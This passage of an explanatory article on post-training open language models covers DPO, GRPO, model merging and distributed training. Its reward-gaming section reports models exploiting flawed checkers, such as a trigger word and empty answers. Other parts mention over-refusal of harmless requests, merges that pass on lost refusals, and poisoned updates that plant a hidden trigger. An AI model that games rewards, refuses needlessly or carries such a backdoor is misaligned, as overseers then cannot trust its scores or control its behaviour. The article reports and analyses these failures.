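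Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when the training data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) found this with maths and coding examples.

### Style without knowledge

A model trained on a stronger model's answers may copy their style without learning the facts behind them. Suppose one of those answers gives the date of an obscure treaty. The tuned model may memorise that date, but many such examples mainly teach it to state dates confidently, even for treaties whose dates it never learned. The sign of this problem is that the tuned model scores better in conversation but no better on factual questions.

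Dettmers and colleagues found that a good chat score didn't imply a good score on MMLU, a test of knowledge. Tuning on 9,000 OpenAssistant examples produced better chatbots than tuning on 450,000 examples from FLAN v2, a collection of existing language tasks. This is only indirect evidence about teacher models, since volunteers wrote the OpenAssistant data.

To avoid the problem, builders can test a model's factual accuracy separately from its style and supply missing facts through retrieval or training on source documents. If the model also lacks the underlying skill, a stronger base model is likely to help more than further examples of the teacher's style.

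### Why small files brought in more people

Adapters made fine-tuning practical on hardware that many people already own, and they made the results easy to share. Hu and colleagues reduced the file for a tuned version of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred such versions plus one copy of the original would take 354 GB instead of 35 TB. A rank-16 adapter for the 8-billion-weight model above takes about 88 MB, small enough to publish after every experiment. One server can also keep many adapters in memory and use a different one for each request.

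Free tools have made fine-tuning even easier. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, for example, is a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines Lab's results with an open training library. Specialists now tune models for narrow jobs on a single graphics card. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) tunes a model this way to describe a protein's function from its sequence.

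Quantized builds let many more people run fine-tuned models. A 4-bit build of an 8-billion-weight model fits on an ordinary gaming laptop, while the 16-bit version usually doesn't. Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA wanted local models for privacy, reliability and freedom to experiment, but that their computing power limited what they could use.

A fine-tuner who wants to release a quantized build typically adds the adapter to the 16-bit weights and then quantizes the result. Rounding can erase some of the adapter's small changes. An adapter trained with QLoRA has also learned to correct for rounding in the base model's weights, so it may behave slightly differently on the 16-bit originals. The fine-tuner should therefore repeat the tests on the final quantized file, which most people will run.

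## Training on preferences and checkable rewards

Fine-tuning on the housing charity's 5,000 replies teaches a model to imitate them, but not to tell a good reply from a mediocre one, because the training treats every example as correct. Alignment training teaches the model that difference. In this work, alignment means getting a model to follow instructions, prefer better answers and decline harmful requests. For the charity, that could mean keeping a reply under 100 words, explaining a tenant's rights clearly, and refusing to help a landlord forge an eviction notice.

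Training for one of these aims can harm another. Ettinger and colleagues published Olmo 3's scores after each stage of post-training. In the 32-billion-weight Think version, preference tuning raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model picks the better of two answers, from 69.1 to 78.6. It lowered the score on IFEval, the test of exact instructions, from 83.9 to 80.6. Reinforcement learning then raised the IFEval score to 93.8 and lowered the AlpacaEval score back to 69.1 by the end of the extended run behind Olmo 3.1.

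Safety examples can also make a model worse at other tasks. When the team added some to an earlier model's general training mix, the average score on eight other tests fell from 29.0 to 27.0, mostly because coding and instruction following got worse. Builders therefore need to test each aim separately.

### From human feedback to DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, the main model would drift towards any odd text that the reward model overrates. The objective therefore includes a KL penalty, like the one Riemer and colleagues used against forgetting:

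maximise: average *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, *π* is the model in training, *π*₀ is the same model before this stage, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), keeps four models in memory: *π*, *π*₀, the reward model, and a value model that estimates the reward an answer is likely to get.

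Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers published in 2023, pursues the same objective with no reward model and no new answers. Its derivation begins with the answer probabilities that would maximise the objective:

*π*(*y* | *x*) = *π*₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / *β*) ÷ *Z*(*x*)

The ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. *Z*(*x*) scales the results so that they add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving the equation for the reward gives:

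*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log(*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*)) + *β* log *Z*(*x*)

RLHF normally assumes that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another is σ(difference in rewards), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves a loss that uses only probabilities the models can compute:

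loss = −log σ(*β* × (log-ratio of chosen answer − log-ratio of rejected answer))

An answer's log-ratio is log(*π* / *π*₀). Before training, both log-ratios are 0, so the implied preference for the chosen answer is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and, after some training, the chosen answer's log-ratio is +2 and the rejected answer's is −1. The model is then about 7.4 times as likely as before to write the chosen answer and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the implied preference is σ(0.3) = 0.574 and the loss is 0.554.

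The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss of 0.554, even though the model has become less likely to write the chosen answer. That answer's probability is therefore worth tracking during training, along with the loss.

DPO takes much less compute than PPO. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) compared the two on the same prompts in *Tülu 3*. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, and DPO took about 4 hours on one. PPO also scored slightly lower, although the team didn't try to improve its reward model.

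But DPO is sensitive to its settings. In an earlier test, a version that divides each log-ratio by the answer's length raised the average score from 55.7 to 57.3 after one pass through the data. With the same learning rate and *β*, three passes lowered it to 53.4.

### Rewards from a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In Tülu 3, a correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned none. The method suits mathematics, code and exact instructions. The charity could use it to enforce the 100-word limit, but a program can't easily check whether a reply is kind.

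Most open reasoning models now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that needs no value model. The model answers each question several times, and training compares each answer with the average for its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give the formula for an answer's advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation + *ε*)

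The tiny constant *ε* prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens in answers with negative advantages. It also clips each update, so that moving a token's probability beyond a set range in one step brings no further gain in the training objective. The table shows the advantages for a group of eight answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

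| Correct answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | 0 or none |

If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Olmo 3's training program discards such groups and draws new questions to keep the batch full. For the 7-billion-weight Think model, the team also removed questions that the model already answered correctly more than 62.5% of the time.

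Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. A single correct answer out of eight gets 2.65 times the advantage of a correct answer in an evenly split group. Olmo 3 subtracts the mean but doesn't divide, which reduces the ratio to 1.75. It also drops the KL penalty, which the team found wasn't needed to keep training stable.

Olmo 3 extends the method beyond answers that a program can check. The roughly 105,000 training prompts for its Think models include general chat, for which another model, Qwen3 32B, scores each answer from 0 to 1. These scores are easy to produce, but they again rely on a judge that may overrate bad answers.

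### Recipes that outsiders can copy

Zephyr, which Hugging Face released in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a small team could make a good chatbot with DPO. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on synthetic conversations and then on answer pairs that GPT-4 had ranked. In the comparison by Sudalairaj and colleagues, Zephyr beat Mistral's own tuned model in conversation but not in school mathematics.

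Ai2's Tülu 3 is a more complete recipe. It begins with supervised fine-tuning of Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 on about 939,000 examples. The 8-billion-weight version then trains on about 271,000 preference pairs, followed by about 30,000 prompts with checkable answers. Ai2 published the data, the code and a checkpoint from each stage, so an outsider can copy the whole process or replace one part.

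The table shows average scores after each stage. Tülu 3's averages cover more tests than Olmo 3's, and its largest version was scored on a slightly different set, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
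| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 70.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 | Not applicable |

On these tests, Ai2's tuned versions of Llama scored higher than Meta's. At the smallest size, Tülu 3 8B led by 2.2 points, of which safety tests account for 0.9. Safety was the only area where the model got clearly worse after supervised fine-tuning, so its lead would have been larger without that loss.

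Most of Tülu 3's improvement after supervised fine-tuning came from DPO. At the smallest size, DPO took 80 GPU hours, or $160 at $2 an hour, and added 4.1 points. Reinforcement learning took up to 520 GPU hours and added 0.4. But 43% of DPO's gain came from AlpacaEval alone, and reinforcement learning improved the skills it targeted, raising the school mathematics score from 84.3 to 87.6. A group with little money should start with DPO and add reinforcement learning only if it has a task with a reliable checker.

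Reinforcement learning contributed more to Olmo 3. In the 32-billion-weight Instruct version, the score on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest, rose from 8.2 after supervised fine-tuning to 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. In the smaller Think model, reinforcement learning straight after supervised fine-tuning raised the average score from 70.1 to 71.9. DPO alone raised it more, and using both stages gave the best result. These scores come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

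Both projects published experiments on preference data. For Tülu 3, four models answered each prompt and GPT-4o rated the answers. The choice of judge made little difference. Models trained on GPT-4o's ratings averaged 57.3, and those trained on ratings from the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B averaged 56.6. Adding new prompts helped, but making more pairs of answers from the same prompts didn't. Including answers from the model being trained also helped, probably because the comparisons then covered mistakes it was likely to make.

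The Olmo 3 team found that the gap between the two answers in a preference pair matters more than the quality of the better one. Further supervised fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B lowered an early model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. The team then paired the same kind of answers with much worse ones from the smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO on these pairs raised the average to 72.9. Outsiders can make such pairs with two open models and no human annotators. But this method works only where the larger model is reliably better, and the pairs can't show what a particular community prefers.

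The recipe also works on other base models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2 adapted it to a model Ai2 had pretrained. The order of the stages is less settled. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. The Olmo 3 experiments don't show which order is better, because they never put DPO last.

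### Gaming the reward

Reward gaming, the reward hacking that some open environments allow, can ruin a training run. Ordinary mistakes by the checker are less dangerous. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, at random. Gupta and Joshi measure how much of the training signal is left as:

*J* = 1 − rate of wrong acceptances − rate of wrong rejections = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7

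In theory, the model then learns at about 70% of its normal speed. At *J* = 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers. Lv and colleagues, whose work the review covers, flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a *J* of 0.2. Their Qwen model still scored 72.0% on the mathematics test MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when they flipped only 30%, so the formula is not reliable for every model.

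Checker mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, also in the review, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy was 0.6% after training with this flaw and 85.6% without it. A checker's error rate before training is a poor predictor of such a collapse, because the model may rarely use the trigger at first, but its use can spread as GRPO reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

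When rule-based checkers for mathematics make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, which is safer than accepting wrong ones. Four configurations of popular checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of correct answers rewritten in a different form. Models that act as judges more often accept bad answers. In one set of ten training runs that used such a judge, five collapsed, mostly because the model being trained had learned to submit empty answers.

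Models can also learn reward hacking from training data. In another experiment, six models were trained on data in which only 1.2% of examples contained reward hacking, and two of them began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Anyone who fine-tunes on another model's reasoning should therefore filter it by whether the work is correct, not by its score.

The main warning sign is a training reward that keeps rising while the score on a separate, trusted test stalls or falls. Builders can catch this by regularly reading a sample of highly rewarded answers. Mixing tasks also helps. When the Olmo 3 team trained only on following exact instructions, IFEval scores rose but AlpacaEval scores fell. Training on a mixture of tasks avoided this.

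### Longer answers and needless refusals

Judges often mistake a longer answer for a better one. InstructLab's grading scale even marked down brief answers. In a fifth of the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged for Olmo 3, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. A model trained on such pairs learns to write more, whether or not the extra text helps.

Tülu 3 reduces this bias with the length-adjusted version of DPO. The Olmo 3 team instead kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. This lowered mathematics scores at first, because working through a problem at length helps the model solve it, but after reinforcement learning the model trained on the filtered pairs did better overall. The team suspects that a model that starts out concise makes better use of a fixed limit on answer length.

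Reinforcement learning can introduce a length bias of its own. Standard GRPO averages the loss within each answer, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets the same total penalty as one of 1,000 tokens, spread over ten times as many tokens. Olmo 3 averages over all the tokens in a batch, which removes this advantage for long wrong answers.

A model can also fail by refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, a tenant who asks how to kill mould in the bathroom may get a refusal because the question contains the word "kill". This can happen if the chosen answer is a refusal in every training pair on a sensitive-sounding subject. The remedy is to add pairs in which the helpful answer is chosen and the refusal is rejected.

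In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generate difficult preference pairs from written rules. One model writes requests designed to make another break a rule. When a request succeeds, the rule-breaking answer becomes the rejected one, and the model to be tuned is given the rules and writes a compliant answer as the preferred one. Some rules require helpfulness, so a needless refusal can count as a violation. They report that models tuned this way followed the rules better without becoming too cautious.

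### Gains that appear on one model family

Some published gains from reinforcement learning reflect the base model more than the method. *Spurious Rewards* found that training with correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

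Researchers disagree about why training with random rewards can improve Qwen 2.5. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, which can strengthen a model's existing habits even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen often solves mathematics problems by writing code, and Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using this approach rose from about 65% to over 90%.

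*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that Qwen's training data included test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards lead the model to recall memorized answers.

Memorisation may not fully explain the effects of random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo 2 checkpoints, only 5 billion tokens apart in training, on identical answers with identical random rewards, and the results differed. Luck in which answers were rewarded cannot be the cause, so the finding suggests that small differences in earlier training can change how a model responds to the same rewards.

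The problem affects much of the evidence on reinforcement learning, since 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model. A builder who wants to copy a method should look for results on a second model family and on tests released after the base model. Training with random rewards is another useful check. When the Olmo 3 team tried it, scores stayed flat or fell, which is good evidence that the gains with real rewards didn't come from leaked test questions.

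### Who should set a model's values

Alignment data always reflects somebody's values, often including those of people outside the team that releases the model. Tülu 3 learned to prefer answers that GPT-4o rated higher. The Olmo 3 team used reasoning written by Chinese models and filtered out examples that reflected Chinese political values. In both cases, one developer chose what to accept from another. People who build on Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 inherit those choices unless they train the model towards their own values.

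The best argument for leaving values to the first developer is that a community's choices may harm other people. If a group removes a model's refusal to help with fraud, the victims have no say in that decision. A large developer can also pay specialists to test the model's behaviour once for everybody, which is much easier than checking thousands of derivatives with different rules. Regulators also know whom to hold responsible.

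The best argument for communities is that one set of defaults can't suit everyone. A model that answers explicit questions frankly suits a sexual health clinic but not a primary school. The people who use a model usually know more about their needs than a company in another country does. The company's defaults aren't neutral either, since Zhang and colleagues found that leading models lean secular and individualistic.

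Changing a model's defaults now takes fairly little data. Wang and colleagues drew ten sets of 8 to 13 rules from OpenAI's published rules for its models and generated between 277 and 720 preference pairs for each set. After tuning, average compliance, as judged by a model, rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for a Llama model, from 0.89 to 0.93 for a Qwen model and from 0.83 to 0.92 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Every rule came from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for rules that a community writes itself.

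Communities seem to have the stronger claim to decide how a model handles matters that mainly affect their own members, such as tone, religion or how frankly to discuss health, but the original developer's claim is stronger where a mistake could seriously harm outsiders. The developer can't enforce its choices once the weights are public, though, since anyone can retrain the model. A community also has to decide who speaks for it, because a few people often write most of its data. Publishing the rules and the preference pairs at least lets other members see what changed and object.

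## Merging models and training together across sites

A user who wants one group's improvements in Swahili and another's in arithmetic can sometimes get both by merging the two models, which takes minutes. Groups can also combine their work earlier by training one model together over the internet and averaging their weights at intervals.

### Task vectors and the common base

Most merging methods work on task vectors. A task vector is the tuned weights minus the base weights:

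*τ* = *W* − *W*₀

If fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.0131 to 0.0128, that weight's entry in the task vector is −0.0003. An adapter is already a task vector in compressed form.

Merging usually needs models with a common base, because their tables of weights must have the same shape and their units should be in the same order. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the model's behavior unchanged. But if one unit responds to dates and the other to negation, averaging the original model with the swapped copy gives two units that each respond to a mix of both. Two models trained from scratch will almost certainly order their units differently, while two fine-tunes of one base keep the base's order. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) developed a way to line up the units of separately trained networks before averaging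 them, but with language models it is easier to start from the same base.

Crisostomi also shows that a task vector approximates a gradient, which helps explain when merging works. If two groups each take a single step of gradient descent from the base model, the sum of their task vectors is exactly the step that training on both datasets together would have taken. After that, their models diverge because each group computes its next step from its own weights, without correcting for the other's changes. A long fine-tuning run can therefore produce a model that is better at its specialty but merges less well.

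### From averaging to evolutionary search

Plain averaging is the same as adding the mean task vector to the base. Task arithmetic is more flexible:

*W*merged = *W*₀ + *λ*(*α*₁*τ*₁ + *α*₂*τ*₂ + …)

Each *α* sets how much of one model to use, and *λ* scales the total. A negative *α* subtracts a model's changes, which can remove a behaviour.

Both methods have trouble when task vectors disagree. If one model raises a weight and another lowers it, the changes partly cancel, and the merged model doesn't fully keep what either one learned. TIES tries to prevent this by trimming each task vector (setting its smallest entries to zero), picking the sign with the larger total at each position, and averaging only the entries with that sign. The table applies these steps to two short task vectors, trimming the smallest entry of each.

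| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| Task vector B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Plain average | 0.55 | −0.1 | 0.025 |
| A after trimming | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | − | none |
| TIES result | 0.55 | −0.4 | 0 |

In the second position, plain averaging leaves a quarter of A's change, while TIES keeps all of it and discards B's, which helps A's skill but hurts B's. Versions of TIES differ. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) gives a formula that divides by the number of models rather than the number that agree, which would make the second entry −0.2.

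DARE, one of the methods that *Merge and Conquer* (2026) uses to add languages to a model, randomly drops a share *p* of the entries in each task vector so that fewer entries collide. It divides the rest by 1 − *p*, which keeps the expected size of each change the same. With *p* = 0.5, vector A might become (1.2, 0, 0.1). Many builders then apply TIES to the resulting vectors, but *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) notes that plain linear merging can beat this combination, depending on the models and settings.

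Someone still has to choose the merge settings, and there can be hundreds if each layer gets its own. Evolutionary search automates this. It starts with random recipes, builds and tests each merged model, keeps the best ones, and makes new recipes by mixing and slightly changing them. Testing takes nearly all the computation. A search through 750 recipes with a 1,000-question test would need 750,000 answers. Crisostomi's version reduces the computation needed for testing by up to 50 times with item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates ability from a small number of informative questions. Since the search picks whatever scores highest, builders need to check the result on a second test that wasn't used in the search.

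### What a merged model keeps

The clearest measurements come from image recognition in 2023. Researchers fine-tuned CLIP, OpenAI's image model, separately on eight tasks such as reading street numbers and recognising cars. When Ilharco and colleagues first tested task arithmetic, merging two of these models kept on average about 99% of the individual models' accuracy, and merging all eight kept about 91%. Yadav and colleagues, who introduced TIES, compared the average accuracy (in percent) of merged models with that of one model trained on all eight datasets together.

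| | Smaller CLIP | Larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate specialists | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on the pooled data | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| TIES merge | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Plain average | 65.8 | 79.6 |

Pooled training beat merging easily, and by more on the smaller model. If groups can share their data and somebody can pay for the training run, they should pool the data. Merging is for cases where the data is private or lost, or where nobody can afford another run.

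Language models seem to follow a similar pattern. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, merged models most reliably keep their parents' skills when the parents are of similar size, their tasks are related, and the method deals with conflicting changes. According to the same survey, merging can also distort a model's confidence, making it worse at signalling when it is unsure even if it is as accurate as before.

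Hitit and colleagues tested a merging approach closer to what a hobbyist would do. They took 12 public fine-tunes of each of four Llama and Qwen models, merged random selections regardless of what each fine-tune was for, and tested the merged models on 16 general benchmarks. The table shows averages over the four base models.

| Models merged | Task arithmetic: merges that beat the base | Change in points | TIES: merges that beat the base | Change in points |
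|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 | 78% | +0.11 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 | 85% | +0.14 |
| 8 | 100% | +0.87 | 85% | +0.17 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 | 75% | +0.13 |

Most single fine-tunes were worse than their base on these general tests, but merging many of them produced a slightly better model. One likely reason is that each fine-tune does some accidental damage in a different direction, so the damage cancels out when they are merged. Two newer methods that reshape the task vectors more aggressively lost 2.4 and 5.4 points with 12 models. Hitit and colleagues link these losses to how far the methods moved the weights from the base.

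These results are consistent with the CLIP figures because they measure general ability rather than each parent's speciality. In a true average of 12 models, each task vector shrinks to a twelfth of its size. The merged model can therefore lose most of one parent's skill in Swahili, for example, even if its general ability improves.

TIES performed poorly partly because of its settings. After preliminary tests, the team multiplied the changes from TIES by 0.1 and those from task arithmetic by 1, so TIES could hardly change the model. The formula for task arithmetic adds all 12 vectors at full strength, yet the team describes the method as effectively averaging them. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check whether their software adds or averages the vectors.

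Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four base models. This claim is doubtful because, in the same comparison, 75% of the individual Qwen3 4B fine-tunes outscored the supposed best one, so the team must have picked the wrong reference model. The comparison with the base models doesn't have this problem.

### Merging and safety

A task vector contains everything that changed in fine-tuning, including any damage to refusals. If fine-tuning made the Swahili group's model more likely to explain how to forge documents, a merge will probably carry over some of that change along with the Swahili. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that common merging methods transfer an unsafe model's misbehaviour as well as its expertise.

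Averaging can also help by diluting the change when only one of several parent models has lost its refusals. Hitit and colleagues cite several studies in which weight averaging made models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Subtraction can remove bad behaviour too, though it can remove refusals just as easily. Ilharco and colleagues tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

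A merged model's safety is hard to predict from its parent models, and the usual benchmarks don't measure it. Hitit and colleagues ran 16 benchmarks, none of which tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Someone who merges two models that each passed a safety test still has to test the merged model.

### ColD Fusion and Git-Theta

Two research projects from 2022 and 2023 tried to use merging to let communities maintain a model. Colin Raffel, who argued in Communications of the ACM for building models like open-source software, worked on both.

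ColD Fusion turned merging into a repeating cycle. Contributors download the shared model, fine-tune it on their own data and send back the weights. A central repository averages these weights and publishes the result as the new shared model. The contributors don't have to reveal their data, and regular averaging stops their models from drifting far apart. In the experiments, the researchers simulated the contributors, using 35 public datasets and RoBERTa, a small text model from 2019. Models fine-tuned from the final shared model scored 2.33 points higher on average than models fine-tuned from RoBERTa.

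ColD Fusion does not seem to have produced a lasting community model. It was designed for models that classify text, and developers soon moved to much larger models that generate it. It also had no strong defence against contributors who sent back harmful weights.

Git-Theta, the version-control tool for weights, could have kept the records for such a project, but it doesn't seem to have caught on either. Builders kept uploading whole checkpoints to Hugging Face. Its newer storage system also saves space, by splitting files into chunks and uploading only those that changed, but it treats weights like any other file and can't merge them. Neither system saves much space after full fine-tuning, which changes nearly every weight.

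### Training over the internet

The cycle behind ColD Fusion is now more common inside training runs. In ordinary training on many chips, each chip computes a gradient on its own share of the data, and all of them exchange gradients after every step, which requires very fast cables. For example, the gradient of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that Prime Intellect trained in late 2024, takes up 40 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Sending it once over the slowest connections in the run, at 500 megabits per second, would have taken nearly 11 minutes, while computing a step took about 23 seconds.

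The solution was DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind that makes the exchanges infrequent:

1. Every site starts from the same weights and trains alone for many steps on its own data.
2. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared starting weights.
3. The sites average these differences.
4. An outer optimizer, which also takes earlier rounds into account, uses the average to update the shared weights.

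The difference in step 2 is a task vector with its sign reversed, so DiLoCo is a form of repeated merging. It works better than merging once at the end because the sites' models have less time to diverge between merges.

In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) synchronised sites every 100 steps and sent each number in one byte instead of four, which together cut communication by a factor of 400. Sites trained for 38 minutes between exchanges. Each exchange took a median of 103 seconds within the United States and 469 seconds across three continents, so the chips were computing 96% and 83% of the time, respectively. Synchronising less often reduces communication further but can slow learning. In *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), which tested a model with 1.1 billion weights, a run with 500 steps between exchanges started out behind and caught up only gradually.

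Covenant-72B, the largest run of this kind so far, compresses the differences much further. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe, each site divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each of these takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position:

(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

Each site's update is 146 times smaller than at full precision. The site keeps what it didn't send and adds it, slightly reduced, to its next update, so small changes that persist are eventually sent. Sites exchanged updates every 30 steps, spending about 20 minutes computing and 70 seconds communicating each round.

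Lidin and colleagues give the download speed as 500 megabits per second, but this can't be right. Each update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 20 of them at that speed would take over ten minutes. They probably meant megabytes per second, which is much faster than most home connections.

### Checking strangers' work

A distributed training run that admits anyone must handle contributors who are careless, lazy or hostile. INTELLECT-1 avoided this problem by admitting only approved participants. Covenant-72B was open to anyone with suitable hardware and paid for useful work through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. The payments gave people a reason to cheat.

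Covenant's validator, a program that scores each site's work, samples the updates and measures the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying each one. An update that lowers the loss gets a good score, and a running rating reduces the effect of chance. The validator also checks whether the update helps more on the data assigned to that site than on other data. If it doesn't, the site has probably copied another site's work, so it gets a negative score. The system also scales the updates to a typical size so that no single site can dominate the average.

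These checks are good at catching useless updates. They seem weaker against an update that plants a behaviour triggered only by a rare phrase, because that update could still lower the loss on ordinary text.

Reinforcement learning allows stricter checks. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which outsiders only generated answers to mathematics and coding problems, while a trusted cluster did all the weight updates with a version of GRPO. A contributor could still cheat by generating answers with a smaller, cheaper model, so each answer came with a compact fingerprint of the model's internal computations.

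A validator ran the finished answer through the correct model and compared the resulting fingerprints with the contributor's. This was up to 100 times faster than writing the answer, because a model can process existing text all at once but has to write new text token by token. Creating the fingerprints slowed contributors by only about 1%. Other checks caught answers that stopped suspiciously early, and a formula assigned the problems so that nobody could pick easy ones. The system penalised and expelled contributors who failed.

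This division of labour also suits slow connections. Contributors needed only updated weights, which took about 14 minutes to send out, and they could work from a version two or more steps old. In preliminary tests on a small model, using answers generated with weights up to four steps old did no visible harm. Contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trusted cluster.

Jaghouar and colleagues say that consumer graphics cards can do this work, but a contributor would have needed at least three 24-gigabyte cards. The model's weights took up 62 gigabytes, and the fingerprints would have revealed a smaller, quantized copy.

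### What the runs achieved

Lidin and colleagues gave several models the same tests. The table shows the models' scores on MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25%. The AI company Nous Research began training Consilience on Psyche, its network for distributed training. LLaMA-2-70B and K2 were trained in ordinary data centres.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 |
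| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B shows that a training run open to strangers can match a conventional one of similar size, such as LLaMA 2. But Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023, and open models have improved a lot since then. Covenant's tuned version also scored 63.9 on school mathematics, compared with 79.0 for K2's. Covenant's run used less than half the computing of Olmo 3 32B, estimated by multiplying weights by tokens.

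Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, and INTELLECT-1, with a quarter as many weights, beat it on all seven tests. These scores come from a rival team and cover only a checkpoint from Consilience's first run, which Nous Research had not presented as finished. Still, they are poor for a model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens.

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning. Two weeks of further training raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from 76.6 to 78.8 and its coding score from 66.1 to 67.8, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The model also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one of the goals. The run showed that the infrastructure for training across sites worked, but few users would notice the improvement in the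 model.

### How many were volunteers

None of these runs has an exact count of volunteers, and the numbers were small in any case.

| Run | Known participants | Who could join | Paid or unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 30 | Approved sponsors | Donated computing |
| INTELLECT-2 | 18 named | Anyone who passed the checks | Not clear |
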